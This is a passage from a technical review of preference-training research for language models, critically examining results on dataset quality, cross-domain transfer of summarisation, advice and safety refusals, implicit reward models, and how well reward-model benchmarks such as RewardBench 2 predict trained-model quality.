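| GSM8K | 71.3 | 76.8 | 77.3 | 74.9 | 71.9 | 72.2 |
| MATH | 36.2 | 43.1 | 41.9 | 39.2 | 37.7 | 36.3 |
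| HumanEval | 72.7 | 80.5 | 78.7 | 76.1 | 76.3 | 84.5 |
| Average of 14 | 56.6 | 59.6 | 58.5 | 58.4 | 57.0 | 58.1 |

No dataset lowered either model's average score, so general preference training doesn't have to make a model less capable. In experiments by Feuer and colleagues, however, DPO on UltraFeedback lowered Llama 3 8B's "world knowledge" score by one to two points. Their tests and training settings were different, and it isn't clear which explains the disagreement.

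The code pairs lowered scores outside their own subject the most. Llama gained almost 13 points on HumanEval but lost 10 on ARC Challenge, 7 on HellaSwag and more than 6 on WinoGrande. Qwen gained 12 points on HumanEval and lost 3 on WinoGrande, with almost no losses elsewhere. Djuhera and colleagues also trained six other models, from 1 to 8 billion parameters. After training on the code pairs, all six improved on HumanEval and got worse on WinoGrande, and five got worse on ARC Challenge, though by no more than 5 points.

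Training on only code may have changed how Llama rates short pieces of ordinary text. That would move its scores on tests that only compare the probabilities of listed options, without much change in what it can do. Llama's scores fell furthest on tests of this kind, but did not fall on GSM8K, where it has to work through a problem. TruthfulQA also compares probabilities, and there the score rose by 9 points, although nothing in the code pairs is about popular misconceptions.

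UltraFeedback raised Llama's MATH score from 12.1 to 18.8, although only about 2,200 of the dataset's pairs are mathematical. The code pairs, which contain no mathematics, raised the same score by 3 points, so some of the improvement may come from something general, such as stating the final answer in the form the test requires.

The same data could also affect the two models differently. UltraFeedback slightly lowered Llama's IFEval score, from 72.5 to 71.6, but raised Qwen's from 68.1 to 75.7. A developer can't assume that a dataset will affect two models the same way, even if they are the same size and had the same earlier training.

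Tulu had the highest average of the five on all eight models, but it also has about 25 times as many pairs as HelpSteer2. Although the settings were fixed, the two main models were trained on each dataset for one pass in batches of 128, or about 2,100 updates for Tulu and 80 for HelpSteer2. The ranking therefore reflects both the quality of the data and its quantity. Training on equal-sized samples from each dataset would have separated the two. Second place is also uncertain because, for the six other models, the results listed under UltraFeedback in the paper's summary appear under the ORPO mixture in its detailed results, and vice versa.

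UltraFeedback took some of its prompts from TruthfulQA. Unless someone removed those prompts before training, some of the gain on TruthfulQA may come from training on its questions.

None of the 14 benchmarks measures tone, and nobody compared the models' replies, so the results can't show whether any dataset made a model warmer. They also can't show whether a change in tone, like the one students produced with restyled UltraFeedback answers, caused any of the gains and losses.

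### Filtering five datasets into one

Djuhera and colleagues then used their labels to build UltraMix, a dataset 30% smaller than Tulu. They built it in four steps:

1. Keep a pair only if Llama 3.3 70B rated the prompt good or excellent and harder than "very easy", and FsfairX scored the chosen answer above the rejected one.
2. Drop the quarter of each general dataset whose chosen answers scored lowest, and keep only the top fifth of the code pairs.
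3. Remove duplicate prompts, which leaves 170,000 pairs.
4. Add 17,000 pairs in mathematics and code, then 3,000 that ask for information or reasoning, some with prompts of only average quality.

UltraMix beat Tulu on all eight models, averaging 56.0 against 54.0 on Llama and 62.1 against 59.6 on Qwen. On Llama, it came close to the code pairs on HumanEval (69.1 against 70.7) without their losses on other benchmarks.

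About 81% of UltraMix comes from Tulu, so it is largely a cleaned version of that dataset. A fairer comparison is with Tulu after removing only the pairs whose labels conflicted with FsfairX's scores, which averaged 54.9 on Llama and 60.5 on Qwen. That filter produced nearly half of UltraMix's advantage over unfiltered Tulu on Llama and over a third on Qwen. But applying the same filter alone to all five datasets combined gave 51.7 on Llama, which is below unfiltered Tulu, and the paper doesn't explain why.

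The gain from the final step is less certain. The 170,000-pair version did worse than Tulu on code and IFEval, so the researchers added data to fix those weaknesses and reran the same benchmarks. Part of the later improvement may come from fitting the dataset to the tests. They credit the last 3,000 pairs with raising Llama's average from 55.4 to 56.0, but those additions can't be the only change, because UltraFeedback's share of the mixture fell from 9.2% to 4.4% in that step, which would mean removing several thousand of its pairs. The paper also reports only one run for each dataset, so it is unclear how much an average would vary by chance.

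FsfairX is used to check the labels, choose which pairs to remove and rank the rest. If it gives higher scores to a certain style, UltraMix will contain more of that style, and benchmarks with answer keys won't show it.

### Chat data for reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. This makes preference training harder, because many chains can lead to the same answer. Ideally, DPO would add up the probabilities of all the chains that lead to an answer. In practice, developers sample one chain for each answer, so the result depends heavily on which chain they get.

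Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients*, reduce this noise with a method called BVPO. They compute one training signal from answers with their working and another from answers that the model gives with its working switched off, and then combine them:

combined signal = α × signal with working + (1 − α) × signal without working

Only the signal that includes the reasoning depends on the sampled chain. If α is 0.5, the variance from sampling falls to a quarter, since variance scales with the square of α. This also introduces some bias, because the other signal does not include the reasoning.

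They trained three models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output but had no previous preference training. For each UltraFeedback prompt, a model wrote five responses, and a reward model picked the best and worst based only on their final answers. The table gives the average score on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | DPO | BVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen 1.5B | 44.7 | 47.8 | 48.7 |
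| R1-Qwen 7B | 60.5 | 61.0 | 62.3 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3 8B | 74.7 | 75.2 | 76.1 |

The smallest model gained the most, 4.0 points, but ordinary DPO alone gained 3.1. So most of the improvement came from the preference pairs rather than the new method. On the larger models, DPO added only half a point.

The models' reasoning survived training on chat data, which Zhu and colleagues describe as general conversation with no special mathematical content. However, the audit found that about 4% of UltraFeedback's prompts are mathematical and another 13% are about code. On those prompts, a reward model that scores correct answers higher would teach accuracy as well as manner. The models also learned from their own answers, which probably pulled them less far from what they already did well.

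### Lower preference loss, no mathematics

UltraFeedback had a very different effect in an experiment by Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*. To find out what a model learns from the pairs, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features. Many of these correspond to something recognisable, such as code comments or legal terms. The researchers froze the original model and trained a small adapter that could only strengthen or weaken these features at one layer.

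For comparison, they tested models trained with ordinary full fine-tuning. Both kinds of training used SimPO, a method related to DPO that has no reference model and so no explicit penalty for drifting from the starting model.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Preference loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, original | 53.5 | 30.1 | 55.8 | 6.99 |
| Gemma 2 2B, full fine-tuning | 4.4 | 50.3 | 61.4 | 2.19 |
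| Gemma 2 2B, adapter | 7.1 | 42.0 | 56.1 | 2.58 |
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 75.7 | 33.9 | 61.0 | 6.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B, full fine-tuning | 77.8 | 58.2 | 59.4 | 2.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, adapter | 0.0 | 43.7 | 62.1 | 2.46 |

Mathematics scores collapsed in three of the four trained models, although the preference loss fell in all four. The exception was the fully fine-tuned 9B model, a public release by SimPO's developers, who presumably tuned the training more carefully. Preference training on UltraFeedback therefore doesn't always ruin mathematical performance, but a falling loss doesn't indicate whether it has.

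Besides getting worse at arithmetic, the adapter models dropped in AlpacaEval win rate from 8.5% to 1.0% for the 2B model and from 34.7% to 0.2% for the 9B model, and much of their output was incoherent. The "preference gain" here means only that they scored better on the training objective, not that their answers improved. Their MMLU gains are also doubtful as evidence of learning. The original models scored 30% and 34%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while Gemma 3 4B, which is smaller than the 9B model, scored 61% in the persona experiments. A problem with the test's format probably lowered the original models' scores.

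Ferrao and colleagues used a language model to identify features related to style, such as lists, markdown and punctuation, and features related to honesty, safety and ethics. They then switched off the adapter's control over each group. In the 2B model, switching off control of the style features raised the loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while doing the same for the honesty, safety and ethics features raised it only to 2.63. The difference was smaller in the 9B model, where the loss rose from 2.46 to 3.21 and 2.67 respectively. UltraFeedback's GPT-4 grades covered truthfulness and honesty, but style was an easier way for the adapter to separate the chosen answers from the rejected ones.

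When the researchers trained new adapters without access to style features, TruthfulQA scores rose by 4 points for the 2B model and by less than 1 for the 9B model. The 9B model's GSM8K score recovered from zero to 18.6%, still far below the original 75.7%, but the 2B model's fell further, from 7.1% to 2.0%. The researchers suspect that the smaller model uses the same features for formatting and calculation, in which case removing its preference for styled text would also make it worse at mathematics.

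## Training on one domain and testing on another: summaries, advice and safety

The benchmarks in the five-dataset comparison mostly tested skills that the preference data hardly covered. Transfer to a new domain is a milder test. Since 2020, researchers have studied it by training models to summarise Reddit posts and testing them on news articles. In 2026 a group at the University of Sheffield added two more pairs of domains, one of engineering and cooking advice and the other of dangerous requests about cybercrime and violence.

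### From Reddit posts to news articles

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected about 64,800 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a reward model on the comparisons, then used it with PPO to train a 6.7-billion-parameter language model. Without further training, that model summarised news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Labellers rated its news summaries well above those of a model trained only by SFT on Reddit summaries, and almost as highly as those of an equally large model trained on news, although the PPO model's summaries were only about half as long as the news-trained model's.

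The reward model also transferred to news summaries. It agreed with the labellers 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with one another (66.9%).

Stiennon and colleagues did not train on news because their labellers preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary, the human-written one that comes with the dataset. Later studies often measure win rates against these same reference summaries, so a high win rate on news may be weaker evidence of quality than it seems.

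In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) repeated the test of Reddit-trained summarisers on news, using LLaMA 7B as the model and GPT-4 as the judge. The model trained with PPO beat the SFT model in both domains, but both did worse on news by about the same amount, so PPO's advantage there came from summarising better in general. PPO had a clearer advantage in instruction following, where its win rate fell much less than SFT's when the models were tested on prompts containing several steps that build on one another.

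The improvement came with a loss of variety. Kirk and colleagues had each model write 16 summaries of each of 500 texts, and the PPO model's summaries of the same text were much more alike in wording and meaning. Its summaries of different texts were also slightly more alike. They take this as evidence of mode collapse, in which a model drifts towards one style whatever the input. Strengthening the penalty for departing from the reference model reduced both quality and variety, although in theory it should have preserved variety.

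### Three pairs of domains and seven training settings

Both studies used one kind of preference training, PPO. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared five kinds on three tasks. To see the effect of each later stage, they started from versions of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B that had no chat training.

| Task | Source domain | Target domain | Score |
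|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Reddit posts | CNN and Daily Mail articles | win rate against the human summary |
| Advice | the forum r/AskEngineers | the forum r/AskCulinary | win rate against the preferred human reply |
| Safety | requests about cybercrime | requests about violence and physical harm | share of replies that a moderation tool does not flag |

GPT-5-nano judged the summaries and the advice. In a check on 60 pairs of advice from each forum, individual annotators agreed with the judge between 62% and 80% of the time. On average, they agreed with one another 69% of the time on engineering and 77% on cooking. For summaries, Karouzos and colleagues relied on similar checks in earlier studies, which used GPT-4.

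The seven training settings differ in which domain supplies the data for each stage:

| Setting | Data for SFT | Data for preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Base | none | none |
| SFT baselines | source, target, both, or a larger model's target answers | none |
| Source-only | source | source |
| Direct alignment | none | source |
| Mix-SFT | source and target | source |
| Target-SFT | target | source |
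| Pseudo-labelled | a larger model's target answers | pairs built from those answers |

The source-only setting tests transfer most directly, because the model trains on no data from the target domain. Mix-SFT and target-SFT suit a developer who has good answers in the target domain but no comparisons between them.

### KTO, ORPO and GRPO

Besides DPO and PPO, Karouzos and colleagues used three newer methods. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) doesn't need pairs. Each answer simply carries the label "desirable" or "undesirable", like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from a user. With equal weight on both labels, the loss is

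desirable answer: 1 − σ( β × (log-ratio − drift) )

undesirable answer: 1 − σ( β × (drift − log-ratio) )

The log-ratio is log( p(answer) / q(answer) ), as in DPO, and the drift measures how far the model has moved from the reference model on average. If β is 0.1, the drift is 1 and a desirable answer has a log-ratio of 5, the loss is 1 − σ(0.4), or 0.40. If the drift were also 5, the loss would be 0.5, the same as before training. The loss on a desirable answer falls below 0.5 only when the answer's log-ratio is greater than the drift.

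ORPO (odds-ratio preference optimisation) combines SFT and preference training in one stage and needs no reference model:

loss = −log p(chosen) − λ × log σ( log( odds(chosen) / odds(rejected) ) )

The odds of an answer are p / (1 − p). If the chosen answer has a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.1, their odds are 0.25 and 0.11, the ratio is 2.25, and σ of its logarithm is 0.69. With λ at 0.1, the value in these experiments, the second term adds only 0.04 to a first term of 1.61. With this setting, ORPO mostly trains the model to imitate the chosen answers and only slightly pushes it away from the rejected ones.

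GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a form of reinforcement learning. PPO trains an extra network to estimate what score to expect for an answer. GRPO instead samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each with the group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If a reward model gives four answers the scores 2, 3, 3 and 4, their advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training makes the last answer more likely and the first less likely, and the other two have no effect.

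DPO, KTO and ORPO are offline methods, which train a model on a fixed set of answers. PPO and GRPO are online methods, which use answers the model generates during training.

### A gap of 32 points and a gap of 4

Here are the summary results for Llama in the source-only setting, where all the training data came from Reddit.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Reddit (source) | News (target) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
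| Base | 44.97 | 15.96 | 29.01 |
| SFT | 59.57 | 36.07 | 23.50 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.30 | 59.69 | −15.39 |

GRPO and DPO scored within a point of each other on news summaries, the target domain, so a developer who wanted such summaries would hardly notice a difference. This is despite GRPO's generalisation gap, the usual measure of how well training transfers, being about an eighth the size of DPO's.

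The gap after preference training combines the model's earlier gap, its gain on the source and its gain on the target.

gap after = gap before + source gain − target gain

After SFT, the Reddit score was 23.50 points higher than the news score. DPO raised the Reddit score by 30.30 points and the news score by 22.02, which widened the gap to 31.78, so most of DPO's gap was already there after SFT. GRPO raised the Reddit score by 3.00 points and the news score by 22.71, which narrowed the gap to 3.79. The two methods gained almost the same amount on news, and DPO's gap is larger almost entirely because it improved much more on Reddit. About 73% of DPO's Reddit gain carried over to news.

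PPO had the best news score of the three and what appeared to be the best gap, but its Reddit score fell by 15 points. Karouzos and colleagues partly attribute this drop to forgetting and PPO's instability. A negative gap can therefore be a sign that the model has lost performance in one domain.

They conclude that offline methods "fail to transfer" unless the developer adapts them to the target domain. DPO's 22 points on news are hard to reconcile with that. The large gaps they report for KTO and ORPO are also weak evidence of over-specialisation. KTO without SFT had a gap of 38.00, but the base model already had one of 29.01, and KTO raised its news score from 15.96 to 41.00. ORPO scored 60.96 on Reddit and 35.30 on news, almost the same as SFT, so its preference training added almost nothing in either domain, as one would expect from its loss.

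The ranking of the methods doesn't hold for the other model either. On OLMo, which is nearly the same size, source-only DPO had a gap of about one point and GRPO a gap of 8.30, so the method that appears to specialise more differs between the two models. Both models are small, and Karouzos and colleagues note that larger ones may behave differently or forget less.

As in the experiment by Rafailov and colleagues, part of the gap probably comes from the summaries the model is compared with. After SFT on news alone, Llama had a win rate of 54.90% on news and 66.20% on Reddit, 11 points higher in the domain it had not trained on. It also beat the Reddit summaries more often than the model trained on them did. Reddit users wrote these summaries for their own posts, and they are probably easier for Llama to beat.

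One way to avoid this problem is to compare the model with its earlier version, so that the quality of the human references doesn't affect the result. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on Anthropic's dialogue data, using several rounds of DPO and a merge of earlier versions as the reference model. The trained model beat the SFT model in 68.4% of comparisons on dialogue prompts and 58.7% on prompts from UltraFeedback, so about half of its lead over 50% carried over.

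### Why fixed pairs might favour their own domain

DPO learned something specific to Reddit, since a quarter of its gain did not transfer beyond it. Karouzos and colleagues suggest this is because offline methods keep training on the same pairs. Each step strengthens whatever separates the chosen summaries from the rejected ones, including habits that suit only Reddit. An online method keeps producing new summaries as the model changes, so it doesn't reinforce one fixed set of differences.

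Earlier work on DPO gives this idea some support. A DPO model can also score answers, using the quantity β × log( p(answer) / q(answer) ) from its loss, which researchers call its implicit reward. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared this reward with ordinary reward models trained on the same pairs, by counting how often each scored the preferred answer higher.

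Ordinary and implicit reward models did about equally well on new pairs from the training dataset, with the ordinary one ahead in 52% of the experiments. On other datasets, the ordinary one was ahead in more than 90%, by about 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most. When Lin and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on Anthropic's dialogue data, both kinds reached 70.8% accuracy on that data, but on five other datasets the ordinary one averaged 64.1% and the implicit one 59.7%. The implicit reward model also did worse when trained on Reddit summaries and tested on news summaries.

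In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated why implicit reward models do worse than ordinary ones. They trained both kinds to prefer replies that agree with a statement to replies that disagree. Both were always right on replies with the original wording. On reworded replies with the same meaning, the ordinary models were still always right, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time because they had learned to prefer particular words.

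The reason is that an ordinary reward model scores an answer from an internal representation of the whole text, while DPO raises the probability of the exact words in the chosen answer. Answers with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. Under DPO, however, the probabilities of all possible next words must add up to 1, so making "Yes" more likely as an opening may make "Absolutely" less likely, although it means the same.

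This explains poor transfer to new wording, but not to new subjects. When Razin and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and tested on mathematics and code, the implicit rewards matched or beat the ordinary ones. Reddit posts and news articles differ in both wording and subject, so it isn't clear which result applies. *RMGAP* also reports a lower average score for an implicit reward (55%) than for the best ordinary reward model (70%), but the two had different training data.

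Ranking answers is also a different skill from writing them. Razin and colleagues trained implicit reward models to recognise a route that visits every point in a network exactly once. The models were right 99.3% of the time on new networks but could not write any correct routes. So a model's implicit reward may work well in a new domain while the model writes badly there, or the reverse.

Lin and colleagues found that the difference affected further training. They ran two more rounds of DPO on Gemma 2B, using a reward model to choose the best and worst of the model's new answers. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with an ordinary reward model, but only to 11.1% with the implicit reward.

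### Mixing in some news

Adding human-written news summaries to the SFT data helped Llama about as much as preference training on Reddit did. SFT on both domains scored 57.31 on news, compared with 58.09 for source-only DPO. Doing both, with mixed SFT followed by DPO on the Reddit pairs, raised the news score to 68.50, Llama's best result without text from a larger model. That model's gap was 19 points, so choosing the model with the smallest gap would have ruled it out.

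The same Reddit pairs had much less effect after SFT on news alone. DPO raised the Reddit score from 66.20 to 67.83 and the news score from 54.90 to 56.82. When Karouzos and colleagues added Reddit SFT before DPO, the scores rose to 91.88 and 65.56. DPO seems to have required a model already trained on the kind of text in the pairs to have much effect.

They also report that the order of two rounds of SFT matters, with a news score of 56.40 if the news data comes first and 35.22 if it comes last. That would be strange, because the most recent training usually has the strongest influence. The labels may be swapped. The scores reported for news first (67.23 and 56.40) are close to those for SFT on news alone, and the scores reported for Reddit first (61.00 and 35.22) are close to those for SFT on Reddit alone. If the labels are swapped, the last round had the strongest influence, as usual.

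### Answers from a larger model

Developers often have no preference labels in the target domain and can't afford to collect them. Wu and Choudhury, in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, propose training a reward model on source preferences while reducing the difference between its internal representations of the two domains. Karouzos and colleagues used pseudo-labelling, which replaces human labels with labels from a model. They had a teacher model, Llama 3.3 70B, write three answers to each prompt in the target domain, then labelled each of these as chosen and the human answer from the dataset as rejected.

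This produced by far the highest news scores. The table separates the effect of the teacher's writing from the effect of the domain.

| Training data for Llama | News score after SFT | News score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original Reddit data | 36.07 | 58.09 |
| The teacher's Reddit summaries | 44.15 | 62.88 |
| The teacher's news summaries | 83.37 | 78.50 |
| A tenth of the teacher's news summaries | 83.68 | 77.08 |

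Replacing the Reddit data with the teacher's Reddit summaries added 4.79 points to the DPO score, and replacing those with the teacher's news summaries added another 15.62. So the domain mattered more than the quality of the writing. A tenth of the data did about as well as all of it.

For Llama, training on the comparisons gave no improvement over plain SFT. SFT on the teacher's summaries scored 83.37, and DPO on the pairs then lowered the score to 78.50. KTO, ORPO and GRPO scored between 80 and 83. The pseudo-labelled result for Llama is therefore mainly evidence that a small model can copy a large one. On OLMo, DPO did slightly better than SFT.

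A more serious problem is that the training pairs and the test use the same comparison. Every training pair ranks the teacher's text above the human reference, and the win rate measures how often the judge prefers the student's text to a human reference. In a check of 200 news pairs, GPT-5-nano preferred the teacher's summary 96.5% of the time. Karouzos and colleagues take this to confirm that the pairs are sound, but it also means that a student could raise its win rate just by writing more like its teacher, whether or not news readers would want that. The human references are also weak summaries if the labellers in 2020 were right to prefer an article's first three sentences to them. Ratings from people, or a comparison with good summaries from another source, would show how much of the improvement is real.

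### The same summary sixteen times

Like Kirk and colleagues, the Sheffield group measured variety by having each model write 16 summaries for each of 500 news articles. Semantic diversity is 1 minus the average similarity in meaning between summaries of the same article, so it is 0 when they all mean the same thing.

| Llama, semantic diversity | SFT | DPO | KTO | ORPO | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
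| Source-only | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Mix-SFT | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Pseudo-labelled | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

With Reddit data, DPO and PPO roughly halved the variety that remained after SFT, which agrees with the earlier result for PPO. With the teacher's data, variety fell to 0.07 after SFT alone, so the main cause must be the teacher's uniform writing, not the preference loss. According to the paper, online methods preserve variety. They did with pseudo-labels, but source-only PPO had the lowest variety in its row.

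Low variety between summaries of one article matters little, because a reader needs only one summary and it should stick to the facts. It is worse when summaries of different articles sound alike. The source-only DPO model began its summary of a piece about diets with "Some of the latest food fads are worth a try, others are bonkers". The pseudo-labelled model began its summary of the same piece with "The article discusses", and used the same opening for a travel article about a Greek island and a column about video technology in football. Its summaries then reported what the author argues and what the article also recommends.

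This full sequence of stock phrases appeared in 0.2% of the human summaries, 10.5% of the teacher's and about 10% of those from the pseudo-labelled model, which had copied it from the teacher. The count includes only exact matches, so looser versions may be more common. The judge didn't penalise the formula. It compares two summaries of one article at a time, and each summary is fluent and sensible when read alone. A developer training a model for its voice would need to read outputs for many prompts side by side.

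### Engineers in the kitchen

The gaps for advice were close to zero with nearly every method, and the paper infers that helpfulness transfers more readily than the style of a summary. The scores before training suggest instead that the gap for Llama was small because it started out better on cooking questions. With no fine-tuning, it won 54.59% of comparisons on engineering questions and 61.37% on cooking questions. After SFT and DPO on engineering data, it won 60.73% and 61.45%. The gap was under one point, but the model had gained 6 points on engineering and almost nothing on cooking. On summaries, DPO had a large gap even though most of its gain transferred.

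Karouzos and colleagues also suspected that the judge was missing a problem with tone. In one example, a user asked why recipes put chopped vegetables under a roasting turkey. The engineering-trained model explained that the vegetables stop the bird from sticking and soak up fat that could smoke or catch fire. A model trained on some cooking data during SFT talked about stock, herbs and gravy. Both answers are helpful, but the researchers thought the first sounded like an engineer.

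So they wrote a second judging prompt, which asked for a professional culinary persona and discouraged engineering jargon.

| Llama on cooking questions | Standard judge | Domain-aware judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on engineering | 60.08 | 57.06 | −3.02 |
| SFT and DPO on engineering | 61.45 | 57.62 | −3.83 |
| SFT on cooking | 64.94 | 61.45 | −3.49 |
| SFT on both | 60.68 | 60.24 | −0.44 |
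| SFT on both, DPO on engineering | 58.80 | 60.94 | +2.14 |
| Pseudo-labelled DPO | 75.52 | 79.00 | +3.48 |

The models trained only on engineering lost 3 to 4 points, as the researchers expected. But the model trained only on cooking answers lost 3.49 points, so engineering training can't explain its drop. The new prompt may favour polished, professional prose over the way people talk on a cooking forum. That would also explain why the pseudo-labelled model, which copies a large chat model, gained the most. The experiment shows that changing a few words in the judging prompt can shift a score by more than many of the differences between training methods.

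### Refusing a different kind of harm

The safety training pairs came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset in which annotators marked which of two replies to a harmful request was safer, even if both were unsafe.

This may be why most source-only training achieved so little. After GRPO with a reward model trained on the cybercrime pairs, 43.9% of Llama's replies to cybercrime requests and 39.5% of its replies about violence passed the moderation tool, compared with 38.4% and 32.9% for the base model. The paper concludes from the similar SFT results that cybercrime refusals do not transfer to violence. A simpler reading is that the model never learned to refuse cybercrime requests, so there was no refusal behavior to transfer.

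KTO without SFT did better. On OLMo it raised the share of safe replies from 35.9% to 74.5% for cybercrime and from 48.2% to 76.5% for violence, so the gain for violence was about three quarters of the gain for cybercrime. DPO without SFT reached only 55.2% for cybercrime and 58.1% for violence. On Llama, KTO reached 70.5% for violence without SFT, but only 35.5% when SFT on the cybercrime data came first. This is probably because SFT taught the model to imitate replies that were merely the less harmful of two, though the paper doesn't test this.

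The pseudo-labelled models show that refusals can transfer very well. Their teacher was instructed to decline harmful requests and offer safe alternatives, and they trained only on its replies about violence. On Llama, every method except PPO then scored above 95% for violence and above 99% for cybercrime, which was now the unfamiliar domain. Karouzos and colleagues tested each pair of domains in only one direction, but this result in effect tests the reverse. A model that refused every request would also score 100%, so a developer would need to test harmless requests too.

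Later preference tuning could undo some of the gains from this training. SFT on the teacher's replies brought OLMo's scores to 99.8% for cybercrime and 95.6% for violence. DPO on pairs that preferred those same replies then lowered them to 74.5% and 63.1%, while KTO and ORPO kept both above 95%.

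## Whether a good reward-model score predicts a better trained model

PPO and GRPO, the online methods in the Sheffield experiments, need a reward model, and so does best-of-n sampling. Training a language model with every available reward model would be expensive, so developers usually compare reward models on a benchmark of prompts with answers of known quality. A reward model does well if it scores the better answer above the worse ones. But developers care about the language model trained with the reward model, which the benchmark does not test.

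### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses one chosen answer and three rejected ones for most prompts, instead of the pairs in the original 2024 RewardBench. A reward model gets credit only if the chosen answer scores highest, so guessing gives 25%. The format is much harder than it may look, because a reward model that wins 80% of separate comparisons would beat all three rejected answers only 51% of the time (0.8³) if its mistakes were independent.

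About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are previously unpublished questions from real chatbot users. There are six categories:

- Factuality (475 prompts): the rejected answers contain errors, some of which a language model inserted on instruction.
- Precise instruction following (160): only the chosen answer obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u.
- Mathematics (183): only the chosen answer is correct.
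- Safety (450): the chosen answer handles a risky request properly, often by refusing.
- Focus (495): the rejected answers respond to a slightly different question.
- Ties (102): several answers are right, as when a user asks for a colour of the rainbow. Right answers should all score above wrong ones, and the gap between the two groups should exceed the spread among the right ones.

The final score is the unweighted average of the six categories, none of which tests tone. Malik and colleagues wanted answers that are objectively right or wrong, so they avoided subjective preferences and dropped debatable kinds of safety prompt, including requests that treat the model as human. A reward model can therefore score well and still be poor at judging style. A Skywork reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B scores 73.1 on this benchmark, but what appears to be the same model did little better than guessing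 on the creative-writing pairs in *Beyond Correctness*.

### A strong link to best-of-n, a weak one to PPO

Malik and colleagues first tested whether benchmark scores predict how well reward models perform in best-of-n sampling. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model without preference training, generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests, including GSM8K and IFEval, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its selections was 0.87. That figure comes from answers by a fairly weak model, because when the researchers tried stronger ones, so many answers were correct that the selection made little difference.

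They then used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. A version trained with DPO on the preference data used to train many of the reward models averaged 60.3.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built from Tulu, with matching prompts | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three like these, but trained on flipped labels | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
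| Two built from Tulu, with different prompts | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

Among the first nine reward models, a gap of almost 19 points on the benchmark led to a gap of about one point after PPO, and the best result came from a reward model that scored only 55.5. All nine trained models scored close to the DPO model. Training with the top-scoring reward model of the 17, which scored 72.6 on the benchmark, raised the starting model's score by just 0.4 points.

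The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about 0.7 across all 17 runs and about −0.7 without the three deliberately bad reward models. The benchmark can identify a broken reward model, but its ranking of the decent ones is at best useless for predicting PPO results. Other benchmarks, including the original RewardBench, showed the same pattern.

Malik and colleagues attribute the losses in the last two rows to a mismatch, in which the reward model either came from a different starting model than the one in training or had learned from different prompts. The starting models were fairly similar, since Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct both come from the same Llama base model. The paper doesn't establish why the mismatch hurts. The Llama-based reward models were the best of the 17 at choosing among Tulu's own answers, so they probably don't misjudge the answers Tulu writes at the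 start of training. The losses more likely arise because Tulu's answers change during training, or because of how the scores are spread. With only five mismatched runs, it is hard to say how general the effect is.

They advise copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own starting model, rather than downloading the finished reward model.

### When the better answer depends on the user

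A developer working on tone might prefer a benchmark in which both answers are sound and the preference is personal. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 such pairs, each for a different user. The questions come from an existing collection about art, lifestyle and society. Each comes with the user's earlier questions and a list of about five things the user wants the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash was given this list when it wrote the chosen answer, and was told to avoid the items on it when it wrote the rejected one. In one pair, the user wants help talking to a supervisor. The chosen answer suggests how to approach the conversation, while the rejected one goes into technical detail.

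People rated the chosen answers about 4.9 out of 5 for fit to the user's list and the rejected ones about 1.5. According to the paper, the two differ only in this fit, but the rejected answers also scored about half a point lower for relevance and helpfulness, so some of them were worse in other ways too.

In the main test, the reward models were given the question and the answers but nothing about the user. Most scored between 60% and 75%. Gemini 3 Flash, which had also written the answers, scored highest, at 72% to 76% depending on the subject. When it was also given the user's list of wishes, it scored 98% to 99%. Adding the user's earlier questions made reward models less accurate on average, unless another model first turned those questions into a list of likely wishes.

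A reward model given no information about the user can only predict what most people would want, so the main score is a rather indirect measure of personalisation. Style may also help with that prediction. A simple classifier using only the frequencies of words such as "the" and "of" picked the chosen answer 61% to 65% of the time. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence against a stylistic shortcut, but several of the reward models did little better than the classifier.

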